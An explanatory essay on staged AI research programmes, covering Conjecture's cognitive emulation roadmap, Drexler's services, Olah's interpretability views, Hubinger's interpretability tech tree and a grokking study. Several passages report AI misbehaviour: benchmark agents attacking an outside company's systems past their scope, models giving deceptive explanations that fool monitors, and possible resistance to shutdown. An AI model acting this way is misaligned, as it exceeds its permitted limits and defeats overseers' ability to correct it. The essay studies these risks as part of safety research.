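# Staged research programmes for understanding AI systems before building superintelligence

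## What these programmes propose, and why

In a staged research programme for understanding AI, developers build each more capable system only once they understand the last one or know how to make the next one understandable. Several groups have proposed such programmes. They differ on what kind of system to build and what would count as understanding it, but they all start from the problem that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them, and cannot fully explain how those systems work.

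### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. The networks behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, with billions of parameters or more. The input is a stretch of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program then repeats one step an enormous number of times. It runs the network on some text, compares the predictions with the token that really came next, and uses calculus to find which way to nudge each parameter so that the error shrinks a little. In symbols:

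θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the parameters, L(θ) is the error on the current text, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The error is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct token. Researchers call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Developers add further rounds of training afterwards, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing what this one "less interpretable" process produces.

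The builders can know all of that procedure. They choose the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the data and the updating rule, and they can print out every number in the finished network. But nobody chooses those numbers, so nobody has decided what steps the network takes to get from a question to an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the work to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, from the AI company Conjecture, compares the trained network to a patient's genome. A laboratory can sequence the whole genome, but doctors can interpret only a few of the mutations in it.

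For example, suppose someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A programmer would write two tables, one from cities to states and one from states to capitals, and a rule that looks up the city in the first table and the result in the second. Anyone who can read the program can predict its answer for Houston without running it, and can explain why it fails on a city missing from the table. They can also tell which entry to edit if Texas moved its capital, and be sure that the edit wouldn't change the answers for cities in Ohio.

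A trained language model answers the same question without any table that a person wrote. To learn how, Anthropic's researchers had to examine the inside of the model. They found a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. As Amodei describes it, activity standing for "Dallas" triggers activity standing for "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". So the network takes two steps much like the programmer's. But the researchers learned this only after training, by manual work. At the time they had found only a small number of circuits, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

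Understanding how a program works matters more when its task has greater consequences. Conjecture imagines a social network with a hand-written recommendation program, to which someone adds a line that cuts the popularity of an ethnic minority's members by 10 per cent. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it. A trained recommender might treat the same people just as badly without anyone having written a line of code that causes it.

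### Three grades of understanding

In the sense these programmes need, builders understand a system to the degree that they can use knowledge of how it works to predict, explain and deliberately change what it does, including in situations they have not tested.

The lowest is prediction, where developers do well on some quantities and badly on the ones that matter. OpenAI has published log-perplexity figures for its models, which the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists beside the abilities that appeared at each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Models below 0.8 had what OpenAI calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a fall from 0.99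 to 0.8 means that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37 to about 45 per cent. No one could have predicted from that change that models would become good at breaking into computers, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear where. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and grants that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

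The next grade is explanation by mechanism, and the Dallas circuit is an example. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define "comprehension" as the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do, which covers both explanation and prediction. They treat the ability to instruct a system and the ability to control it separately.

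The highest grade is the ability to change a model deliberately and foresee the effects. Anthropic's researchers can do part of this. They can locate a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for some concept, and turn it up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The experiment is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted all the other effects of the change. Conjecture sets a stricter target, which it calls "deliberate teaching". Researchers would add one piece of knowledge to a model, check whether and how the model absorbed it, see how it affects behaviour on other inputs, and undo the change if something unintended happened. For example, a model might unintentionally learn about human psychology from the comments programmers leave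 in their code. Conjecture reports progress on this but calls the research highly speculative.

### Stages, gates and the end point

A stage is a step in a research programme with its own systems, research questions and permitted level of capability. A gate is a condition that developers must meet before work on the next stage begins. Pachocki proposed something close to a gate in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he gave no first limit and no date. A gate that relied on perplexity alone would also have missed the nearly three years of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,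 observes that the two models score about the same because most of that progress came from training after the prediction phase.

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. How far is a matter of convention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition, which Critch and Krueger quote, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The technology is limited to that of 2010 so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first.

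### The argument they share

In most engineering, what people can build depends on what they understand. Conjecture says capabilities are "bottlenecked by understanding", and cites a former Oracle programmer's account of working on the company's database, which runs on millions of lines of tangled code. After changing one line, engineers there run millions of tests over several days, find thousands of failures, and may wait months before the change goes in. Nobody understands the code well enough to go faster, so the product stops improving. There are exceptions to this rule, since farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew of genes, and steam engines ran before there was a science of heat. The rule still seems right as a tendency, and when people did build things they didn't understand, the damage was usually local. A faulty boiler killed people nearby, and engineers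 could then study the wreck.

Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, removes this constraint. Developers can add data and computing power and get a more capable system without learning anything new about how it works. Conjecture acknowledges that the process has some nuance, and developers have learned a great deal about training. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, highly predictive over at least a limited range. OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal, credits the steep improvement in its 2026 models mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Developers' knowledge of the resulting systems has fallen behind. A better aeroplane usually shows that its designers understand aeroplanes better, but a more capable AI system shows at most that its developers understand training better.

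Developers run many evaluations before release, but these test the whole network from outside. Software engineers can test each component of a program separately, whereas a developer who changes a network to fix one evaluation result often worsens another and, according to Conjecture, cannot predict when this will happen. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible twenty-word strings. Testers therefore have to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones, and this assumption is weakest when a system with new abilities faces a situation that has never arisen before.

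Deception makes tests even less reliable. Amodei compares testing for it by conversation to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Pachocki, according to the Free Press Journal, expects current auditing methods to degrade further as models get better at recognising evaluations. Tests can also cause harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, recount how in July 2026 agents that OpenAI had given a benchmark to solve attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then recommended continuing. Investigators could read that reasoning afterwards, which was of some use. But the programmes' premise is only that tests and outward records are not enough, and that would still hold even if testing often succeeded.

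The argument so far would justify care with any trained system. The case for doing the research before building superintelligence also depends on the possibility that a mistake with superintelligence could not be corrected. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete. Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even by unanimous agreement. A system might become prepotent by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, by copying itself and consuming resources faster than people could respond, or by manipulating nations into giving up control. It would not need to be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill an animal without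 being more intelligent than it.

This premise is the most speculative of the four. Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible to build, and they decline to estimate humanity's chances of surviving it. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that tightly coupled complex systems should fail by default, but also contrary research on organisations that have run hazardous technology for decades without a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would still face physical and computational limits. A system with these limits could still be too powerful for people to stop.

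If tests cannot guarantee how a system will behave in new situations, and the first serious failure might be irrecoverable, builders need another reason for confidence before they switch the system on. The obvious candidate is knowledge of how it works. Making systems more capable no longer produces that knowledge, so someone has to pursue it deliberately and hold capability back in the meantime. The premises alone don't justify this last step, which also assumes that understanding is attainable with acceptable time and resources and that developers will wait. Amodei accepts much of the argument but doubts that they will. He calls the progress of the technology "inexorable" and hopes that research on the insides of models will outpace it.

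### Late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas. By the end of November, Mowshowitz was comparing GPT-6.2 with a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Genewein and colleagues credit recent AI systems with producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. The developers do not claim that their understanding of these systems matches the systems' abilities. VandeHei and Allen quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying of AI's growing capability that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", and Evan Hubinger, who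 leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, saying that auditing models for misaligned behaviour "is starting to get really hard". In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's summary of that report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, adds that the most advanced internal systems reportedly produce deceptive explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

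### Four programmes and an opposing view

One programme would build capable systems from small parts that people can understand, as in Conjecture's five-phase roadmap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability leave training unchanged and reverse-engineer the computations inside the trained network. Amodei has set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. Supporters of formal verification would specify what a system may do and then prove mathematically that the system, as modelled, complies. More theoretical researchers want to work out what reasoning and goal-directed behaviour are before anyone builds a machine that is very good at them. Opponents of all four approaches argue that people learn to make a technology safe by building it, using it and fixing what goes wrong, one generation at a time. Their argument depends on the continuity assumption,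 which is that capabilities and risks grow gradually enough for lessons from one generation of systems to apply to the next.

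## Building from small parts that people can follow

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had trained some of the largest openly released language models of the time. The company tried interpretability and several other approaches before it settled on cognitive emulation (CoEm), a proposal to build bounded systems that reason in human-like steps people can follow. Conjecture thought of large language models as powerful engines that still lacked an aeroplane, and its *Our Story* compares the plan to the Wright brothers' approach. Rival inventors neglected control, and many died testing their machines. The Wrights first developed gliders that a pilot could steer and land safely, so that if an engine they added later failed, the aircraft would only descend slowly.

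### Emulating the steps of thought

In February 2023, Conjecture published its proposal to build systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good ...". A conventional chess program examines millions of positions a second, so it fails this standard however well it plays. A program would come closer if it picked out a few promising moves, looked a little way ahead on each and recorded why it rejected the others.

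Conjecture wanted to emulate the logical steps of a thought process, not a brain. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "em" for a simulation of a particular person's physical brain. People might trust an em because they trusted the person and the copying process, but the em itself would be a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. In Conjecture's approach, either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step, as long as the step worked as described and had no hidden effects. Conjecture modelled this on the programming language Rust, which by default rules out certain dangerous uses of memory. Programmers who need to bypass this protection must mark that piece of code "unsafe", so anyone hunting for such errors knows where to look.

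Conjecture used the term "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most of a modern AI system is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as they could and record where and why they used it.

Suppose a company wants software to pay its suppliers' invoices. It could give an AI agent access to its inbox and bank account. Or a programmer could write ordinary code that fetches each invoice, asks a language model for the supplier's name and the amount, compares both with the company's orders, and pays only if they match and the sum is below a limit. The company understands the language model no better in the second design, but the model can return only a name and an amount, so the worst it can do is misread an invoice in a way that happens to match a real order. The company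 can therefore know, without understanding how the model works inside, that it won't empty the account.

Small parts are also easier to test. If a system has ten steps and each can receive ten kinds of input, testing the steps separately takes 10 × 10 = 100 tests, while testing every combination takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Testing the steps separately is not enough if they affect one another in ways their descriptions leave out, because a step could then pass all its own tests and still fail in the assembled system. This is why Conjecture cared so much about hidden effects.

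### Bounded systems as the easier goal

Leahy (2024) separates control from alignment in *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary. Builders control a system if they know what it can and cannot do and it does exactly what they tell it. An aligned system would want what people want. Leahy calls control a subproblem of alignment and says no one has solved alignment. He did not claim that control was enough for safety. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a web page that collects points from his interviews and writings, he acknowledged that a bounded CoEm system would not remain safe if its user gave it a harmful instruction.

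Conjecture chose the human range of ability as the bound because laws and institutions are already designed around it. An auditor can catch a dishonest accountant partly because the accountant can't invent a thousand consistent sets of false books overnight. Conjecture argued that societies have long experience of what people do and of limiting the damage, not that people are especially safe. It also proposed a test of success: builders should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with CoEm systems and see no drastic change in how the arrangement behaves.

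Developers who train ever larger black boxes may not discover that a system has left the human range of abilities until it has already done so. The builders of a CoEm system would know which abilities they had put in, and could stop before that point. The programme was meant to produce capable assistants that people understood, rather than an understandable superintelligence directly. Conjecture hoped to then use these bounded systems to speed up research on aligning superintelligence.

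I̶t is a good argument as far as it goes.

Showing that a pocket calculator can't send email is much easier than showing that an agent with an email account will never send the wrong message. It is hard to build a system that does enough to be useful but is still limited enough for people to show what it can't do.

In 2024, Leahy proposed breaking tasks into basic blocks, getting each block to work perfectly, and combining them. Conjecture built the blocks by fine-tuning language models (training them further on selected examples, some of them artificial) and surrounding them with ordinary software. The blocks have to be almost perfect. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps works only about 37 per cent of the time, and p has to reach 0.9999 before the chain works 99 per cent of the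 time. Leahy said that a CoEm system might write worse poetry than GPT-4 but would do ten simple tasks in order every time, and that if it could do a task once it could do it arbitrarily often, but he gave no measurements. A system that handles one invoice correctly may also fail on the next if the layout is different.

### A platform and a language

Conjecture's roadmap of December 2024 divided the work into five increasingly ambitious phases. Conjecture called it a sketch and had already begun work on the last two phases, so one phase did not have to be finished before the next could start. A reader can still ask what people should understand by the end of each phase, and how anyone would know whether they did.

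Phase 1 is about software infrastructure and has little to do with neural networks. Conjecture's researchers had found that databases, log-ins and deployment slowed them down more than a lack of ideas did. They built Tactics, an online platform where a program can be as short as one line that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal. The platform turns that line into a service that other software can use, and handles security and heavy traffic. By the end of this phase, developers should know how to build and run such programs quickly. Conjecture didn't define a test for when the phase is complete, but it is fairly easy to tell whether a platform works, and Tactics was open to the public when the roadmap appeared.

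Phase 2 is a programming language called CTAC, for Cognitive Tactics. Conjecture argued that language designers have studied how to get computers to do what people want for decades, and that their work had more to offer than abstract philosophy. CTAC is about halfway between a programming language and written instructions to a model. It takes ideas from Ltac, the language people use to direct the construction of proofs in the theorem prover Coq. If an Ltac user writes "try" before a step and the step fails, Coq restores the proof to its earlier state. The same command would be useful with language models, which can fail halfway through a job and leave unwanted changes behind. In most languages, the programmer would have to track everything the failed step might have changed.

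Conjecture also imagined commands with no equivalent in ordinary languages. With "reflect", a system would review a record of its recent steps and write comments on them, though these comments would be further output from the black box and may not describe what caused the steps. "Reify" would turn such a record into a reusable program. Programmers might also track the uncertainty of each result and limit exactly what information a model receives. By the end, designers should know which basic operations a language of this kind needs, but Conjecture gave no way of telling when they had found the right ones. It described the existing CTAC as an early proof of concept.

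### Voyager's library

Phase 3 is horizontal scaling, or getting a system to do more tasks of about the same difficulty. Conjecture's example was Voyager, a program for playing the video game Minecraft that Nvidia and university researchers released in 2023. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write a short JavaScript program for a task such as mining coal. Voyager runs the program in the game, and GPT-4 revises it if it fails. If the program works, Voyager stores it in a library as a "skill" that later skills can use. For example, a skill for making a chest can use the skill for collecting wood.

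GPT-4 never controls the game directly, and its parameters don't change as Voyager learns. Everything Voyager learns goes into the library, where a programmer can read it, correct it or delete it. Conjecture called this a crystalline learning system, because it stores what it learns in separate pieces of code instead of across a network's parameters. Conjecture also imagined a similar system that used an ordinary computer's keyboard and mouse. Such a system would be quite unsafe by default, with no limit on what it might learn. But people could inspect each new skill before allowing the system to use it, or write the skills themselves.

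Conjecture looked through the skill library from one Voyager run and found sensible skills, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", followed by needlessly specific ones, such as "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A competent programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the ore, the tool and the quantity. If Voyager wrote a separate skill for every combination of five ores, four tools and ten quantities, it would have 200 of them, and someone who found an error in one would have to check the other 199. Even if each program were readable, the library as a whole might not be, and it could become as hard to manage as Oracle's database code.

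Conjecture regarded this as the main problem that Phase 3 had to solve. It proposed better debugging tools, records of every instruction sent to a model, human review, and limits on code complexity. One existing measure is cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple program is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A developer could use it to set a limit, rejecting any skill that scores above ten, say. However, Conjecture named no threshold, and the measure leaves out the complexity inside a language model. A line of code that uses a language model to check whether an action is safe counts as a single decision, although the answer comes from a calculation with billions of parameters.

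### Teaching one fact at a time

Some tasks need a better model, however the existing parts are arranged. Phase 4, vertical scaling, aims to make individual parts capable of harder tasks. Conjecture planned for researchers to teach the model deliberately, adding knowledge in small pieces that were each checked and could be reversed. The researchers would then have one record of the information that went into the model and another of the general lessons the model learned from it. Conjecture called the second record "cognitive provenance".

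A model already trained on much of the internet is a bad starting point, because nobody knows everything it has learned, and Conjecture thought reverse engineering it looked hopeless. Conjecture therefore proposed "empty language models", which would first learn patterns but no facts. For example, a model might learn how a sentence about a capital city works, and how to reason from it, before learning the name of any capital. Researchers would then add the facts an application needed, one by one.

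It is unclear whether anyone can separate the two. A network presumably learns what a capital is from many examples of capitals, and invented examples would teach it invented facts. Removing facts afterwards is also difficult. One reader of the roadmap reported almost succeeding in making a small Google model forget who the basketball player Michael Jordan was. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even a single fact is hard to remove completely.

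Conjecture never built a true empty language model. Leahy said he lacked the computing power and staff, and a critic replied that a student with two graphics processors could perhaps make progress. The company instead worked on fine-tuning existing models and predicting how they would behave on inputs unlike the training examples. This is the closest thing in the roadmap to a test of understanding, because researchers could write down their predictions before training and compare them with the results. Conjecture said it thought it knew "how to get all the way", but the roadmap contains no results and no standard for passing such a test.

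Phase 5 is cognitive emulation itself, on a scale large enough for serious intellectual work. Conjecture's example was the techniques that mathematicians pass on to one another, often by word of mouth. One they have written down is forcing, which they use to show that certain statements can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. Turning such intuitions systematically into reusable programs would be a "major milestone". To teach the machine, the experts would have to work out how they think, and they would understand their own subject better as a result. Conjecture did not say how many techniques would be enough, or how to check that a program uses one for the same reasons a mathematician does. Leahy told a reader that he was most confident in the first three phases, but the knowledge that would make a more capable model safe to build comes mostly from the last two.

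### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had described another way of combining bounded parts, called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service does a defined job, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. One service might propose several designs for a bridge, another might look for faults in them, and an engineer would choose. The collection becomes comprehensive when it includes the service of developing new services. It could then do nearly anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any single system pursuing its own long-term goals.

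Drexler relied less on understanding than Conjecture did. He argued that people can control what a component does, even if its algorithm is opaque, as long as they decide its task, its inputs and what happens to its output. The language model in the invoice program would satisfy him, whereas Conjecture would also want to replace as much of it as possible with code. Drexler's version is cheaper and closer to how companies already use AI. But it gives builders less reason to trust a component with new abilities, especially if they can't check its results. For example, a drug-design service may complete its task and stop on time, but still produce a design whose dangers no reviewer notices.

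Both proposals also depend on how the parts fit together. A critic of Conjecture's plan, who noticed its resemblance to Drexler's work, pointed out that dividing a system into components does not by itself make it interpretable or easy to redirect. Its designers have to show that their particular arrangement has these properties. Users may also not want the divisions. A business that has to approve every step will be tempted to connect the services in a loop and let them run without approval, which would create something much like an agent.

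### What stays opaque

Critics of CoEm often focused on the language model at its centre. If the code around it is simple and the model does all the difficult thinking, people still can't follow the part that matters. One critic, an average chess player, thought even the slogan about chess was mistaken. The critic looked only a few moves ahead, had heard that grandmasters look no deeper, and found good moves mostly by an intuition that nobody could put into words. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to the critic to work similarly. If the critic is right, a faithful emulation of human chess would contain a large opaque part.

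Leahy conceded that no one knows how to tell in advance which problems need a neural network. Networks recognise dogs easily, but programmers have never written rules that do it well. He thought a theory that explained the difference might be as hard to find as a solution to the most famous open problems in computer science. Until such a theory exists, developers should use as much ordinary code as they can and keep the neural components as limited as possible. This is sensible engineering, but it is unclear how much of an expert's ability such a system would retain. One critic thought that CoEm resembled attempts to build AI before deep learning, which in the critic's view had not worked at all. How much capability developers would lose by making systems legible depends on whether general methods always beat hand-built ones.

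Other critics doubted that a system with human abilities would stay within human bounds. A person can't copy herself or think a thousand times faster, but software might do both. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of work in one year. One critic argued that if builders forbid this, they gain only the equivalent of one more researcher, which won't solve alignment. If they allow it, they have a new kind of system whose collective behaviour nobody has studied. Builders could choose from many useful speeds between one and a thousand times human speed, but Conjecture still needed limits on speed and numbers as well as on each system's way of thinking. Leahy was aware of part of the problem. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* records his warning that a bounded tool could become dangerous if people removed its limits or put it in an open-ended loop.

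### Whether the hard part can wait

Many alignment researchers worry that a very capable system that can pursue goals and modify itself might resist being switched off, since it can't complete its task while it is off. Its goals might also change as it rewrites its own code. One critic complained that the roadmap left such problems until the end, so researchers could spend years making simple systems easy to understand without learning anything about the kind of system that matters.

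Leahy replied that he hoped to make these problems irrelevant. If builders can't ensure that a system will behave properly, they can choose to build one they can vouch for instead. He also suspected that talk of agents and goals was a sign of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about cells may have to use psychology to predict what a person will do, but someone who could build a living being from scratch wouldn't need it. On this view, predicting whether a system's goals will stay stable is just one case of predicting what the system will do.

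The critic disagreed, and I̶ think with some reason.

A programmer who can read every line of a chess program still predicts its play best by assuming it is trying to win. Knowing the mechanism doesn't make the aim unreal, and a system that resisted being switched off would be just as dangerous if its builders described it in terms of mechanisms. Leahy's first reply is better because it amounts to a gate, requiring builders to recognise when they have stopped understanding a system and then to give up the extra capability.

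The critic asked about that too, since developers often sacrifice legibility to make a system more capable. Leahy answered that this was "a governance problem, not a technical problem". The critic thought governance would be unreliable here because the rewards for capability are so large and there is no clear line between legible and illegible systems. Conjecture's roadmap assumes that nobody goes straight to superintelligence, and refers to *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan, for how to ensure this.

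### No time to start over

In 2023 a reader with a background in neuroscience, who liked the idea of human-like AI, estimated that CoEm would take 10 to 15 years and that mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The reader thought that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million. Another reader said that the company should have started seven years earlier. A third pointed out that a team that started sequencing the human genome late had used a different technology and finished at about the same time as the original project. The example shows that a late starter can catch up, but both genome teams had the same goal, whereas Conjecture had chosen a harder one than its competitors.

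After the roadmap came out, another critic argued that Conjecture's talent would do more good elsewhere. The critic expected companies to build agents out of language models anyway, and thought researchers could try to make those agents follow instructions and write out their reasoning honestly, which might make them safe enough even if they were imperfect. Leahy did not claim that his plan was likely to work in time. He said he would do something far more thorough if he had an unlimited budget and 200 years, and that CoEm was already a "grubby engineering compromise". He considered it the minimum needed to do science on these systems, and thought that more optimistic plans depended on luck. The critic may have been right about the timetable and Leahy about the science, in which case neither plan was good.

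### The end of Conjecture

Conjecture did not get far enough to settle the question. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, funding constraints and commercial competition led it to change its product in 2025. In March 2026 Leahy published *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, announcing that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence.

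*Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports conclusions from the retrospective that are mostly about institutions. Leahy argued that technology had developed faster than society's capacity to govern it, and that technical progress was not enough without trustworthy institutions. The same summary mentions no experiment that confirmed or refuted cognitive emulation, and describes it as a research programme that never became a validated safe architecture. The company's failure is therefore better evidence of how hard such work is to fund than of whether the idea is sound. Conjecture had also withheld most technical details in 2023, for fear of helping companies that were racing to build more powerful systems, and this makes its work harder for others to assess or continue.

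Leahy moved into policy gradually. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* mentions his frequent outreach to British policymakers while he ran the company. He had told his critics that choosing to build illegible systems was political, and by 2026 he was urging governments to agree on a monitored international ban on superintelligence.

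## Reverse-engineering trained networks, from small to large

Conjecture thought it looked hopeless to reverse-engineer a network that had already learned from much of the internet. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do that. They also work in stages, but the stages apply to their methods. They first show that a method works on a network small enough to check thoroughly, then try it on larger ones. Meanwhile, developers keep building more capable systems.

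### Olah's case

Chris Olah has worked on this problem at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which he co-founded. In 2019, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

The benefit Olah ranked highest was that developers could examine a finished network before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. He also hoped that people who understood why a network worked could improve it deliberately, instead of by trial and error as most researchers did. They might then start to worry about what they didn't know. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no danger in a bigger pile, but once they have watched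 an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when nobody has done the calculation.

Developers could also judge a network's reasoning during training, as a teacher marks a pupil's working. Olah's least likely proposal was to use networks as microscopes. Developers would train a network to make predictions, never let it act, and read out what it had learned. A linguist, for example, would study what Google Translate had learned about grammar and ignore its translations. Olah mostly agreed with critics who expected systems that act for themselves to be more competitive.

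Many people who worked on AI safety doubted that anyone could understand a large network this well. Olah thought researchers could turn a network into code that people can read, reversing what a compiler does when it turns a program into machine instructions. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron (one of the small units whose outputs the network combines) could eventually work through them all. Even then, a great deal of work would remain, since programmers had been reading the Linux kernel for decades and had still missed security flaws that AI systems recently found in it.

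*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his theory that very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need, and more capable ones form clearer concepts. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected networks to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human-level ability, after which their concepts would stay sharp but become alien to people. If he was right, interpretability methods would work well on the systems that come just before superintelligence and then begin to fail. Hubinger thought that people with AI assistance might be able to continue understanding networks past that point.

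### Eight problems in order

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) arranges the work into eight levels of increasing difficulty. The main distinction is between best-case understanding, where a researcher picks a part of a network and finds out what it does, and worst-case understanding, where the researcher has to establish whether something exists anywhere in the network. Similarly, an auditor can explain one entry in a company's accounts without showing that no entry conceals a fraud.

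| Level | What researchers would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Say what most of the main parts of a trained model do |
| 2 | Explain how training produced those parts |
| 3 | Use their tools during training to give a part some property, and really get that property |
| 4 | Check a whole model for a property, provided the model is not trying to hide it |
| 5 | Explain how training produced that property |
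| 6 | Train a model to have or lack the property throughout, provided it never becomes deceptive |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops, even in a model that is trying to evade detection |
| 8 | Train that deception away |

Levels 3, 6 and 8 are difficult because training can make the tool unreliable. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects deceptive reasoning. Training may remove the reasoning or change it just enough that the tool no longer detects it, and the developers would see the same reading in both cases.

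Hubinger thought that scale was the only obstacle to level 1, and that more people using existing methods might be enough to reach it for an important model. But he did not think level 1 would do much for safety by itself, since the deception could be in the parts nobody had explained. Level 4's checks are reliable only on models that are not deceptive, and researchers who have no better checks can't tell which models those are. He therefore put the tipping point at level 6, where researchers might not need to catch a deceptive model because they could keep training from producing something a model needs to become deceptive.

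He expected researchers to solve parts of different levels out of order. He also set no limit on what developers could build in the meantime. One reader asked what would happen if researchers reached level 6 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It was unclear whether this would help anyone understand a language model.

### How one small network adds

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add the numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, with 113 as the fixed number. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

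The network soon correctly answered every pair in its training data but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on sums it had not been trained on. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". The network had evidently learned a general method, but no one had programmed it, so the researchers had to work out what it was.

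The method was to turn numbers into angles. A smaller example uses 7 in place of 113. The numbers from 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, so each step is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°. Then 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. This is correct, because 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point on the circle. To add two angles x and y in this form, it has to multiply:

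cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 and 5, the first line is (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the size of one step. The score is highest when a + b − c steps make a whole number of turns. In the example, the answer 1 scores 1.00, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

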